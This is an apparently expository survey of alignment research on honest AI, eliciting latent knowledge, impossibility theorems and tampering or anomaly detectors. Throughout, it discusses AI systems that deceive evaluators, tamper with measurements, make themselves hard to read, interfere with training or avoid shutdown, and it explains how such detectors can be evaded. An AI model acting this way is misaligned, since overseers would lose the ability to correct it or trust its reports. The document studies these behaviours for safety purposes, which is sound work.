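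Christiano answered that people can make a difficulty concrete without formalising it, by giving examples and showing how it defeats particular proposals. He would take the sharp left turn more seriously if people had seen otherwise sound proposals fail because of it. But existing proposals fail for more basic reasons, so he saw no pattern to generalise from. He compared his critics to someone who tells a cryptographer not to bother fixing a known attack because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He accepted that his method would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail in ways nobody can describe, but he hadn't seen one.

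Another commenter worried that, on Wentworth's approach, people could spend forever trying to define a problem that doesn't exist. Wentworth replied that they would have two chances to notice, first if they found no pattern and again if the pattern turned out not to hold when they tried to formalise it.

Soares later tried to find a claim everyone could agree on. He listed some pessimistic assumptions, including that early AIs could gain a lot of ability by means other than gradient descent, and proposed that plans like Christiano's would offer little hope if those assumptions were true. As he understood it, Greenblatt tentatively agreed but Christiano didn't. One commenter accepted only that this specific plan would be much less likely to work, and still considered work on its parts a good bet.

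Soares gives a reason to think that a reporter would need a great deal of ability, but to get back to the problem of truthful AI, he also needs to show that this ability comes with goals. Yudkowsky argued something similar about oracles, which have to choose what to think about. Christiano's reporter might need to make far fewer such choices, because the model has already done the thinking and the reporter only has to put the result into words. But Christiano had no working reporter to point to, and translating very unfamiliar concepts might require a search of its own, so the exchange doesn't settle whether a good reporter can exist.

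### Reading a mind that benefits from being unreadable

Wyeth's 2026 post on the "hard core" of alignment gives a different reason to doubt that reading a model's mind would let us avoid having to choose its goals. He wants the hard core to be narrower than a complete problem, so that finding it would make alignment simpler to think about.

His candidate begins with the difficulty of writing down what it means for a machine to serve a particular person. If developers define that person as whoever has access to a certain terminal, the machine may seize the terminal. They therefore have to let it learn the relationship, as they let an image classifier learn what a cat looks like. But what a person wants varies so much with circumstances that no fixed set of examples can cover it. The machine has to try things and see how people react, which it can't do well until it is quite competent. A competent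 learner can also interfere with its own training, so if the machine becomes competent before it cares about the person, people may lose the ability to correct it.

A commenter objected that developers no longer need a formula, because language models understand human language and can pick out a person from a short description. By the same reasoning, developers could ask for honesty in plain English. Another comment warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, may shift the meaning of the model's words towards whatever earns more reward. "Honest" could then come to mean something like "convincing to the people who give the ratings".

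Wyeth doubts that people could avoid the hard core by making AI systems legible, because a competent system with bad goals benefits from being hard to read. It may work this out for itself even if developers never train it against their mind-reading tools. ELK's supporters hope to notice the problem while the system is still readable. Developers could then go back to an earlier version and hope that the next run doesn't hit on the same idea, but Wyeth regards this as a softer way of training against the tools.

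Restarting training until the reporter finds nothing wrong has the same weakness as using any imperfect detector. If systems with good goals are rare enough, most systems that pass will have bad goals that the reporter missed, so developers would still need a better way to influence which goals their systems get.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that reading an AI's mind will be enough, but it doesn't show that an honest reporter is hard to build.

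### An honest predictor

Wyeth suspects that systems trained only to predict are less likely to interfere with their training, but he thinks they are also much less useful. He mentions Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's group. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that can predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. They call the system honest, even when its answers are wrong, if those answers depend only on the evidence and its starting assumptions, not on what effects the answers would have.

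The system's target is

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

where $P_0$ is a broad set of starting probabilities, $D_n$ is a fixed set of n observations, and $P_n$ is what those probabilities become in the light of the observations. Before training, another process labels the data. It records direct measurements and proved statements as facts, and nearly everything else as something that somebody said. The Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the fact that the society made this claim in 2025. Whether the Earth is accelerating is a separate question, and the predictor has to estimate the answer from all of the evidence. People can therefore ask what is true without asking what a person would say, which is the distinction that ELK's human simulator fails to make.

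Accuracy alone wouldn't make such a system safe, because some predictions come true because they are published. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the published chance of "up" is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of "up" when it is below 10 and a 25% chance when it is above, and every forecast would be correct.

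Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this with *consequence-invariant* training, in which nothing rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of the predictor based on how well they perform in use. In the example, they show that a predictor with the matching symmetry can't favour 10 over −10. The protection is incomplete, because the predictor could still pull the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

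Training could also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of this at any point in training is at most

$$C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar scores on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is instead a trillion, the bound is 100%, which is useless.

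The proof is only a few lines long, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 replies for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make them all. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But Soares is worried about a predictor with a hidden goal, which might make all 10,000 mistakes for a single reason. Bengio and colleagues answer that the pattern is rare whatever causes it, and that nothing in training rewards it directly. They also say that they haven't formally established this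 for any specific scenario, and that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

They acknowledge they have only partly dealt with ELK. The predictor has to explain its answers using statements in ordinary language, and training penalises explanations that don't support the answer. But the predictor might still hold beliefs it can't put into words, or contain a hidden optimiser that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

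The developers of the honest predictor plan to use it as a guardrail that blocks an output if the predictor expects it to raise the odds of harm by too much, so someone still has to define harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, a definition that could withstand optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They don't think the guardrail needs one that good, because the predictor can consider several readings of an imperfect definition and err on the side of caution.

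The predictor also doesn't act, but *AI Safety* (2026) describes how other software could propose an action, such as installing a software patch, and the predictor could forecast the result. This may answer Wyeth's worry about usefulness, but the safety theorem doesn't cover agents built this way. A capable agent that tries thousands of patches is likely to find some whose harm the predictor underestimates.

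### Where the reduction holds

| Where the honesty is | What developers need | What is left to do | Does honesty require choosing an AI's goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own goal | A way to give a capable AI a lasting goal | Make it corrigible and choose a good goal | Yes |
| In a separate reporter | A way to keep the reporter accurate as the model changes | Fix what the reporter reveals | Only if a good reporter must have goals of its own |
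| In a system that only predicts | Training that doesn't produce hidden goals | Define harm and build something that can act | No, if the training works as intended |

Soares's reduction works best for an honest agent, but even then it depends on developers having a method that would also work for other goals. It has a gap when applied to a reporter, which neither he nor Christiano has closed. The reduction doesn't apply to a predictor that has no goals, although developers still have to make sure training doesn't give it any.

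The work left over varies in the opposite direction. Developers who could build an honest agent would know how to direct a capable AI, and might be most of the way to alignment. Those with an honest reporter could still have an agent whose goals they don't know how to change, and those with an honest predictor would have no agent. This is what we would expect from the cost inequality. If A is 100 and an honest agent leaves 20 units of work, building one takes at least 80. If an honest predictor leaves 70, building one might take as little as 30. A developer who chooses the predictor to avoid the problem of setting goals will face it later, unless a guarded agent with imperfect goals turns out to be safe enough.

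## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Soares and Christiano argued about honest AI mostly through examples and analogies. Several papers published since 2024 instead offer proofs meant to show that no method of a certain kind can guarantee honesty or alignment, or reliably check for either. Each proof rests on assumptions, so it doesn't apply to a technique that violates one of them.

### A weather reporter

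The theorem most directly relevant to broad techniques is about ELK. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem using *causal influence diagrams*. Circles represent features of the world, squares represent decisions, and diamonds represent the rewards that training is meant to maximise. An arrow from one circle to another means that the first feature influences the second. An arrow from a circle to a square means that the decision-maker can see that feature.

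The example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so arrows run from the circles for those three measurements to the square for its answer. Sunshine influences the measurements, but nobody measures it directly. The AI may be able to work out from the report whether the sun was shining. The developers see only the same report, so they can't make the reward depend on sunshine itself, and no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward.

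Friedl and colleagues call a feature *latent* for anyone who can't observe it directly. ELK is about features that are latent for the developers. The AI may know more about these because it has better instruments, or because it understands the same data better. For example, a drone's operator may receive all the drone's laser measurements and still be unable to tell what shapes they represent.

In this framework, a trained agent is a rule for how to behave under every possible *shift* in the environment. A shift might be a move to a hotter country, where the average temperature is 20°C instead of 10°C, or a jammed wind gauge that always reads zero. An agent is *robustly capable* if it behaves optimally under every shift. A robustly capable agent whose reward depends on the actual wind will ignore the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

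An answer is *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable, given what it can see. By this definition, an agent that thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond is safe can honestly answer "safe", though a cautious owner would want to know the probability too.

### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Friedl and colleagues use a football referee to show how honesty and truthfulness can differ. Suppose the referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, the referee's call is honest but false, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but ignores them, wrongly believing that they take bribes. This referee's calls are also honest and sometimes false, but the errors come from a mistaken belief about the world.

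Friedl and colleagues prove that if the available evidence always determines the answer, and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof assumes that the answers affect only the agent's own reward, so it doesn't cover self-fulfilling predictions.

Rewarding true answers can encourage honesty even when the agent is sometimes wrong. For example, if video reviewers check all of a referee's calls and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one, the referee's best policy is always to make the call that seems most likely to be right.

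Economists have long known similar ways to get people to reveal what they privately know. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object to the winner every time. ELK is more demanding, because the AI has to stay honest after training, when its answers no longer earn reward.

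### Two agents with the same record

In practice the reward comes from an *evaluator*, a person or a system that decides what the right answer was and rewards the agent for matching it. What training favours depends on when the evaluator makes mistakes:

| Evaluator during training | Evaluator in other situations | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | Never wrong | Honest answers |
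| Wrong only at random | Wrong only at random | Usually honest answers |
| Wrong in predictable ways | Any | Predicting the evaluator |
| Never wrong | Sometimes wrong | Both equally |

Random mistakes do little harm because an agent can't exploit them. If the evaluator marks a random 5% of answers wrongly, a true answer still earns the reward 95% of the time. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the mistakes are predictable, every robustly capable agent is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. An evaluation simulator is a more general version of the human simulator.

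The last row of the table is the impossibility theorem. Its proof uses two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator, which require the same behaviour in every training situation. An agent that aims to match the evaluator, and is capable under every shift, therefore has a perfect training record. If the training strategy does not distinguish between agents with perfect records, it may produce this one. When a shift causes the evaluator to make a mistake, the agent makes the same mistake.

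Suppose the weather reporter's evaluator counts a day as sunny if it is dry and warmer than 15°C, and all the training reports come from summer days on which that rule was right. On a cold, bright day in January, an honest agent says the sun is shining, while an evaluation simulator says it isn't.

Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The formal theorem also assumes that the strategy is *indifferent*, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any agent with a perfect record. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, because if at least one such agent is dishonest, training may produce a dishonest agent.

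The proof also applies to goals other than honesty, because it uses a lemma about any two goals that agree during training and diverge later. Suppose every cat in a set of training photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors. Even perfect labels can't guarantee that an image classifier will learn to recognise cats rather than rooms. People still train useful cat classifiers by collecting more varied photographs and testing the results, so a goal that training can't guarantee may still be easy to reach in practice.

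### What the theorem leaves open

Real training algorithms such as gradient descent find some solutions much more readily than others, and they might nearly always find the honest agent because that agent is simpler or faster. Developers who understood these tendencies well enough would no longer have to treat both outcomes as possible, so the theorem wouldn't apply. Christiano and colleagues were looking for such a tendency when they considered penalising complex or slow reporters, but they found a counterexample to each penalty.

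The theorem also gives no probability. "Not certain to be honest" is consistent with a 99% chance of a dishonest agent or a one-in-a-billion chance. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI. This doesn't conflict with the safety theorem for the honest predictor, which limits the probability of a dangerous result but doesn't claim to make it zero.

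Another way around Friedl and colleagues' theorem, which they suggest as future work, is to use a model's internals. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator may give the same answers for different reasons, and feedback that depended on those reasons could favour the honest one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but somebody would still have to work out what honest reasoning looks like inside a model. There is also a separate hardness result about probes, which are meant to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity.

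Developers can also restrict which questions the AI answers. The theorem applies only if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation. If the AI only answers questions whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a formal proof is valid, there may be no such situation.

The theorem is stronger than it looks in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world using the same variables. The ambiguity would therefore remain even if somebody solved ontology identification, the problem of matching the agent's concepts to the developers'.

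### The cost of agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to become aligned. Nayebi treats alignment as agreement among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective gives each of the D possible states of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, then exchange messages and update those beliefs. They agree on an objective if their expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

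Nayebi makes the conditions very favourable. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and don't try to mislead each other. Even so, the worst case requires a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, proves this using a puzzle. Two agents each hold a secret random number, and the score depends on the sum. Neither can estimate the score closely until the other reveals roughly what their number is. Nayebi calculates that this takes at least $\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$ bits, or about 5.6 bits if they have to agree to within 0.01 with 95% probability. Each further objective has its own pair of secret numbers, so the number of bits required grows with each one.

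Two agents with five objectives therefore need about 28 bits. With a million objectives they need about 5.6 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. The amount of communication becomes impractical only when the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. A world with 100 on/off features has about $10^{30}$ states, and the agents would need about $7 \times 10^{30}$ bits.

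The puzzle also makes the objectives unrelated, so you can't infer anything about the rest from learning one. Human values are probably related. If you know that a person objects to theft, you can guess a good deal about what they think of fraud.

The N² factor is doubtful. The proof obtains it by adding up the communication required for every pair of agents, which counts the same information many times. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, which at 5.6 bits each need about 2.8 million bits. But if each agent sends a 20-bit version of its number to a coordinator, who sends each of them a 20-bit total, everyone agrees closely enough after about 40,000 bits. In any case, Nayebi's plain-language summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, treats the number of objectives as the more fundamental bottleneck, because AI systems don't have to agree with each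 other as long as they agree with people.

The number of states, D, can matter more. Nayebi proves that the number of bits the agents must exchange also grows with D times their initial disagreement for one class of methods, in which the agents first build a common starting belief and no single bit can change their beliefs by more than a fixed factor. Thirty on/off sensors have about a billion possible readings, so if the initial disagreement is 0.1, the agents need on the order of 100 million bits per objective.

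Agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling can do far worse. If their beliefs differ only about a state with probability p, they need about 1/p samples to notice the difference, and Nayebi constructs cases in which p shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. With 100 states, p could be $e^{-100}$, and the agents would need about $10^{43}$ samples. A state that rare would almost never come up by chance, but it could matter a great deal if a system sought it out. This bound depends on the agents having no method except sampling, so it doesn't apply to a proof that covers every state at once, or to ARC's plan to estimate rare failures from a model's weights.

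Nayebi gives an upper bound on the running time of one method. For two agents with limited computing power, a single objective and very loose tolerances, the bound is far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This method may therefore be extremely slow, but the bound does not rule out faster methods.

These results limit alignment only to the extent that alignment requires agreement. Agreement isn't enough for alignment, since an AI could agree with people about every score and still pursue something else. It may not be necessary either, because people who can reliably stop and correct an AI don't have to agree with it about everything.

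### Five objectives in order

Nayebi's way around the barrier is to choose a few objectives that nearly everyone can accept. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

With only five objectives (M = 5), the lower bound that grows with M is tiny. People can also agree on these five without settling any deep moral questions.

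Nayebi first proves that a single reward can't make an agent corrigible in every environment. Suppose an agent gets no reward for shutting down and some for carrying on, and can get more by tampering with its reward than by doing its job. If it simply maximises its total reward, it will avoid shutdown and tamper. Nayebi prevents this by weighting the earlier of the five objectives so heavily that the later ones can't outweigh them.

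For example, let the weights be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and let the task be worth between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, its score for the first objective falls from 1 to −1, so it loses 20 points. It could gain at most 12 points from truthfulness, 5 from side effects and 2 from the task. It gains nothing from the off switch, because waiting already leaves the switch intact. These gains total at most 19 points, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so the agent waits.

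The guarantee weakens gradually if the agent learns these scores imperfectly or plans badly. In a single step, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, and if any irreversible action lowers the fourth score by at least half a point, the constant is 3.2, so a total error of 0.01 means at most a 3.2% chance of failure.

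Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps, but under a condition that few useful agents would meet. An agent's *discount factor*, γ, is the value it places on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. Each of the theorem's safety margins has to be larger than

$$\frac{2W\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where W is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and that is less than a quarter of W. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of its immediate value, which is no use for most long tasks.

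A commenter on Nayebi's summary raised the related worry that an agent that puts one objective strictly first may never get to the second, because it can nearly always do something to make the first slightly more certain. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives test the current step and don't involve planning ahead. The commenter accepted this but thought the challenge was to get a real AI to be short-sighted in the right way, which is again the problem of choosing an AI's goals.

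The third objective, truthfulness, raises the same problem as ELK. In Nayebi's model, an agent's statements count as true if they match the actual state of the world, which neither the agent nor the person can fully see. To train an agent on this objective, somebody has to know which statements are true, including statements about things people can't check. Nayebi suggests testing factual accuracy against retrieved documents, which works for questions whose answers are already known. The guarantee also requires the learned scores to be nearly right in every situation, but Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback in the training situations can't ensure this. An agent that never says anything also gets the highest possible score for truthfulness, so the objective gives it no reason to volunteer that the diamond is gone.

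Waiting for approval protects people only as well as they can judge the plans. Nayebi proves that a fully corrigible agent can still leave people worse off. To guarantee a benefit in a single step, Nayebi assumes that a person vetoes every plan that looks worse than shutting down, given what that person knows. If the agent proposes to swap the diamond for a convincing fake, the owner may see nothing wrong and approve. Five objectives are much easier to agree on than all human values, but developers would still have to find a way to score them accurately and train an agent to pursue them.

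### Is checking for safety intractable?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking whether an AI is safe is *coNP-complete*. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "no" is quick to confirm. Checking safety fits because a single input that makes a system do something catastrophic proves it unsafe.

Yao's proof starts with a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. It then defines an AI that takes values for these variables as input and behaves safely if they make the formula true, and unsafely if they make it false. This AI is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so checking for perfect safety is at least as hard.

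This part of the argument works, but Yao also applies it to realistic safety standards, where it mostly fails. A formula that is false for only one setting gives an AI that fails on one input in $2^m$. The proof therefore covers only tolerances below $1/2^m$, which shrink as the system grows. Yao expects society to demand no more than one failure in a billion. At that tolerance, the proof covers only systems with at most 29 switches. These have at most 537 million possible inputs, so a computer could try them all.

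For larger systems, about 3 billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. Yao rightly objects that a capable AI may seek out rare situations or behave well only during testing, so random tests could miss the failures that matter. But this is the familiar problem of deception, which doesn't depend on coNP-completeness.

Several of the paper's other theorems have more serious problems. One relies on a catastrophe hidden behind a cryptographic function, so that checking for it supposedly requires breaking the cryptography. But in this construction the catastrophe occurs on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would all miss it less than once in a thousand attempts. According to another theorem, safe systems occupy zero volume among all possible systems, so a random search would never find one. But in Yao's own experiment,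 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) met a 1% safety threshold.

Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is an AI that none of them can align, which would mean that no technique could cover every failure. A technique that replaces any AI with a program that does nothing is a counterexample. It always works by Yao's definition of safety, so complete coverage is easy if the result can be useless. The proof describes an AI that does the opposite of what each technique would produce from a harmless system, but it never establishes what the techniques would do to that AI.

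### Undecidability and machines that halt

Checking is impossible if the checker has to work on every possible program. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume that people already have a perfect *judge*, a program that decides whether any given output is acceptable. They ask whether another program could examine any AI and decide whether the judge would accept all of its outputs.

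No checker can correctly predict from every AI's code whether that AI will misbehave. If one existed, somebody could write an AI that runs the checker on its own code, then misbehaves if it passes and behaves well if it fails. The checker's verdict would be wrong either way. This is a case of Rice's theorem, a general result from the 1950s about what programs can determine about other programs.

The proof depends on having to check arbitrary programs, but developers can refuse to run programs that are too obscure to check. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from parts already proved sound and ensuring that each system always stops. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each answer, so it always stops. An agent that calls the network in a loop may never stop unless developers limit the number of steps.

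Once a system is sure to stop, a checker can in principle try every input, but 100-bit inputs alone number about $10^{30}$, too many to try in practice. Melo and colleagues also describe a method that needs much less computation: run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The filtered system satisfies the judge whatever the AI inside it is trying to do. With a perfect judge and a default that is always harmless, inner misalignment would no longer matter much, and nearly all the remaining work would be in building the judge. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment decidable isn't the same as achieving it, and that their article restates established theorems.

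Nayebi uses the same kind of argument to show that nobody can always tell whether a hacked agent will ever misbehave. For a fixed number of steps, Nayebi claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether the chance of misbehaviour is exactly zero. This claim seems too strong. An agent could set 100 switches at random and misbehave only if they meet every condition in a 3-SAT problem. Its chance of misbehaving is zero exactly when the problem has no solution, so a fast test would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Nobody has an algorithm that does this, even after the advances of October 2026. Random tests can show that misbehaviour within those steps is rare, which is useful but doesn't prove that it can't happen.

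### Do the proofs depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis?

None of these proofs assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation doesn't affect them. Friedl and colleagues consider agents that behave optimally no matter how much computing that takes. Nayebi's lower bounds are on bits and samples, and an undecidable problem stays undecidable however fast the computer is. A coNP-complete problem stays coNP-complete even if someone finds a somewhat faster algorithm for it.

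Yao's claim that the computation needed for checking grows exponentially is more open to challenge, because it doesn't follow from coNP-completeness, which is compatible with slower growth. To derive it, Yao would need an additional assumption of roughly the kind that the new 3-SAT algorithms refuted.

### Does any theorem make a technique equivalent to alignment?

None of these papers proves that a technique is alignment-hard, because none shows how to get from the technique to alignment with little further work. Friedl and colleagues come closest, because the lemma behind their theorem applies to every goal, including honesty. The same ambiguity allows training to produce either an evaluation simulator or a system whose goal is to have the vault door shut.

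But a shared obstacle doesn't make the two problems equivalent. A change to training that favours honest reporters, such as the penalties proposed for ELK, need not also favour systems whose goals concern the diamond over systems whose goals concern the door.

The inequality between t and A doesn't help here either. If developers insist on certainty, use only feedback about behaviour, and know nothing about which agents training is more likely to produce, they can't obtain honesty or, for the same reason, alignment. Both t and A are then infinite, so the inequality tells us nothing about how they compare. The comparison becomes informative only when developers accept a small chance of failure, look inside the model, or learn more about how training works. None of the theorems gives a minimum value for t or A under those conditions.

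## Which narrower forms of knowledge elicitation work?

Researchers who test knowledge elicitation on real models usually give up the worst-case guarantee and look for methods that work on the models they have. Most of these methods read a model's internal activity or rely on what training tends to produce, and the impossibility theorem for ELK doesn't rule out either approach. The methods also tend to have more limited goals than ELK.

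### Beliefs or facts

People could want a reporter to tell them what the model believes or what is true. Suppose the vault's AI expects the diamond to be safe but has overlooked a thief. A reporter that conveys the AI's belief has to translate what is inside the AI, so building it means automating *mechanistic interpretability*, the work of finding out how a network computes its outputs. A reporter that reveals the actual danger would have to know more about the vault than the AI does, so building it means automating science.

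Reporting beliefs is the more modest goal, but it may be enough to catch an AI that works against its owner. An AI that tampers with the cameras on purpose has to expect the tampering to work, so reporting its beliefs would reveal the tampering. A reporter that silently corrected the AI's mistakes would make the tampering harder to catch, because its answers would no longer show what the AI expected. The owner loses protection against honest mistakes, such as overlooking the thief. The original ELK report is already close to this goal, since it requires only that a model never give an answer it knows to be worse than another.

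Reporting a model's beliefs is still hard, even if the reporter always follows its own dictionary. The dictionary links words to parts of the model, and training rewards any dictionary that makes people's answers true. A wrong dictionary might link "diamond" to the model's representation of eggs. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter could therefore work out what people would say and then build a dictionary that makes it true, which is no better than a human simulator. Someone training a French translator can get corrections from French speakers, but the model provides no such corrections for its reporter.

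One proposed remedy is to have interpretability experts supply the training answers. The reporter would learn to explain small pieces of the network, then larger ones, and eventually the model's conclusions. It could also record when each concept first appears during training, since a concept is easier to identify if people know what the model was learning at the time. But the reporter would copy the experts' mistakes, and the experts can't yet interpret most of a large network.

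This way of looking at ELK divides it into three grades:

- *Eliciting beliefs* means getting the model's answers to questions people already know how to ask. The answers are wrong where the model is wrong, and they omit details people have no words for.
- *Eliciting information* means getting everything the model believes, or at least a warning when an answer leaves something out.
- *Eliciting knowledge* also requires a guarantee that the beliefs are true.

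Jade shows why the warning matters. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an AI guarding some jadeite at the time plans to turn it into nephrite, which is useless to the owner. A reporter of beliefs would say that the jade will still be there. A reporter of information would try different refinements of the owner's concepts, notice that the answer depends on which one it uses, and also warn the owner that something is happening that they can't yet understand.

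As models become more capable, more answers would carry this warning. The owner would have to trust the AI blindly or waste much of its ability by limiting it to plans that people understand. Eliciting knowledge is difficult for a different reason, because whatever checks the model's beliefs against the facts needs checking too.

Experimenters mostly score a model's answers against the facts, since nobody has an independent record of what the model believes. This is reasonable if they ask about things the model probably knows.

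### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, based an experiment on the SmartVault. They ask whether, when every measurement indicates success, the AI succeeded or something interfered with the measurements. They assume that developers have several measurements of the same outcome, a model that predicts those measurements well, and a *trusted set* of cases simple enough for people to rule out tampering.

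Each case in the vault dataset is a short Python program. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, then a "protector" and a "robber" each run commands. The three measurements are how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other commands fake the shine reading and the printed text. There are 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 others, of which 10% are fake successes and 40% are real ones.

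The other three datasets are less like the vault example. One has stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may forge the bank's website instead. Another has texts that a set of rules may have changed, and the question is whether a particular rule applied. The last has programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one, which gives the right result for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

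The technique that did best on the stories works like this:

1. Train the model to predict all the measurements.
2. Collect untrusted cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that something tampered with some of them but not others.
3. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell these cases from trusted ones.
4. Apply the probe to cases where every measurement is positive, and treat those that resemble failed tampering as suspect.

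The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the right answers. On the stories and the altered texts, looking for traces of failed tampering beat the baselines but did much worse than the trained probe. On the computer programs, the baselines beat the new techniques. The models predicted even the test results poorly there, with an AUROC of about 0.8, so they may have had little knowledge to elicit.

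A detector of this kind covers specification failure only where someone has set up measurements. If no sensor monitors the guards, the detector won't reveal that a plan injures them. It also misses inner misalignment that involves no tampering, such as the system that holds the vault door shut in a fire. It should catch some deception, but Roger and colleagues produced the tampering with templates and written prompts, not by training an AI to tamper. A capable AI might tamper only when it could fool every sensor at once, leaving no failed attempts for the probe to learn from.

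### Flagging unusual mechanisms

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, the idea behind ARC's search for a tampering detector, checks only whether a model made a prediction in the usual way. Developers need a trusted set of cases in which the model worked normally, and they flag any case in which its internal computation looks different. Somebody then has to investigate the flagged cases.

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to test knowledge elicitation. The models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in a question and follow a faulty rule when the name Bob appears. Each question also has a difficulty rating, so researchers can study a model on easy questions with Alice and then test what they can learn from it about hard questions with Bob.

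Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could do well on this test by spotting the name alone. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and held some out for testing, which made most tasks harder. They built their detectors from the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using new names of both kinds. A typical detector measures how far the model's internal activity is from its average on the trusted questions.

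The average AUROC over all the detectors varied greatly between tasks and between the two models:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Comparing city populations with a threshold | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all the models and tasks, and detectors tended to fail together. The scores of two detectors that measured internal activity in different ways had a correlation of 0.97, so using both would add little. Detectors based on how much each part of the network affected the answer had a lower correlation with these, 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds didn't help either.

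Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had much better results with a method that doesn't look at internal activity. They change the model's weights slightly, many times, and record how the loss on each input goes up and down. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should move together. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with n trusted inputs:

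$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

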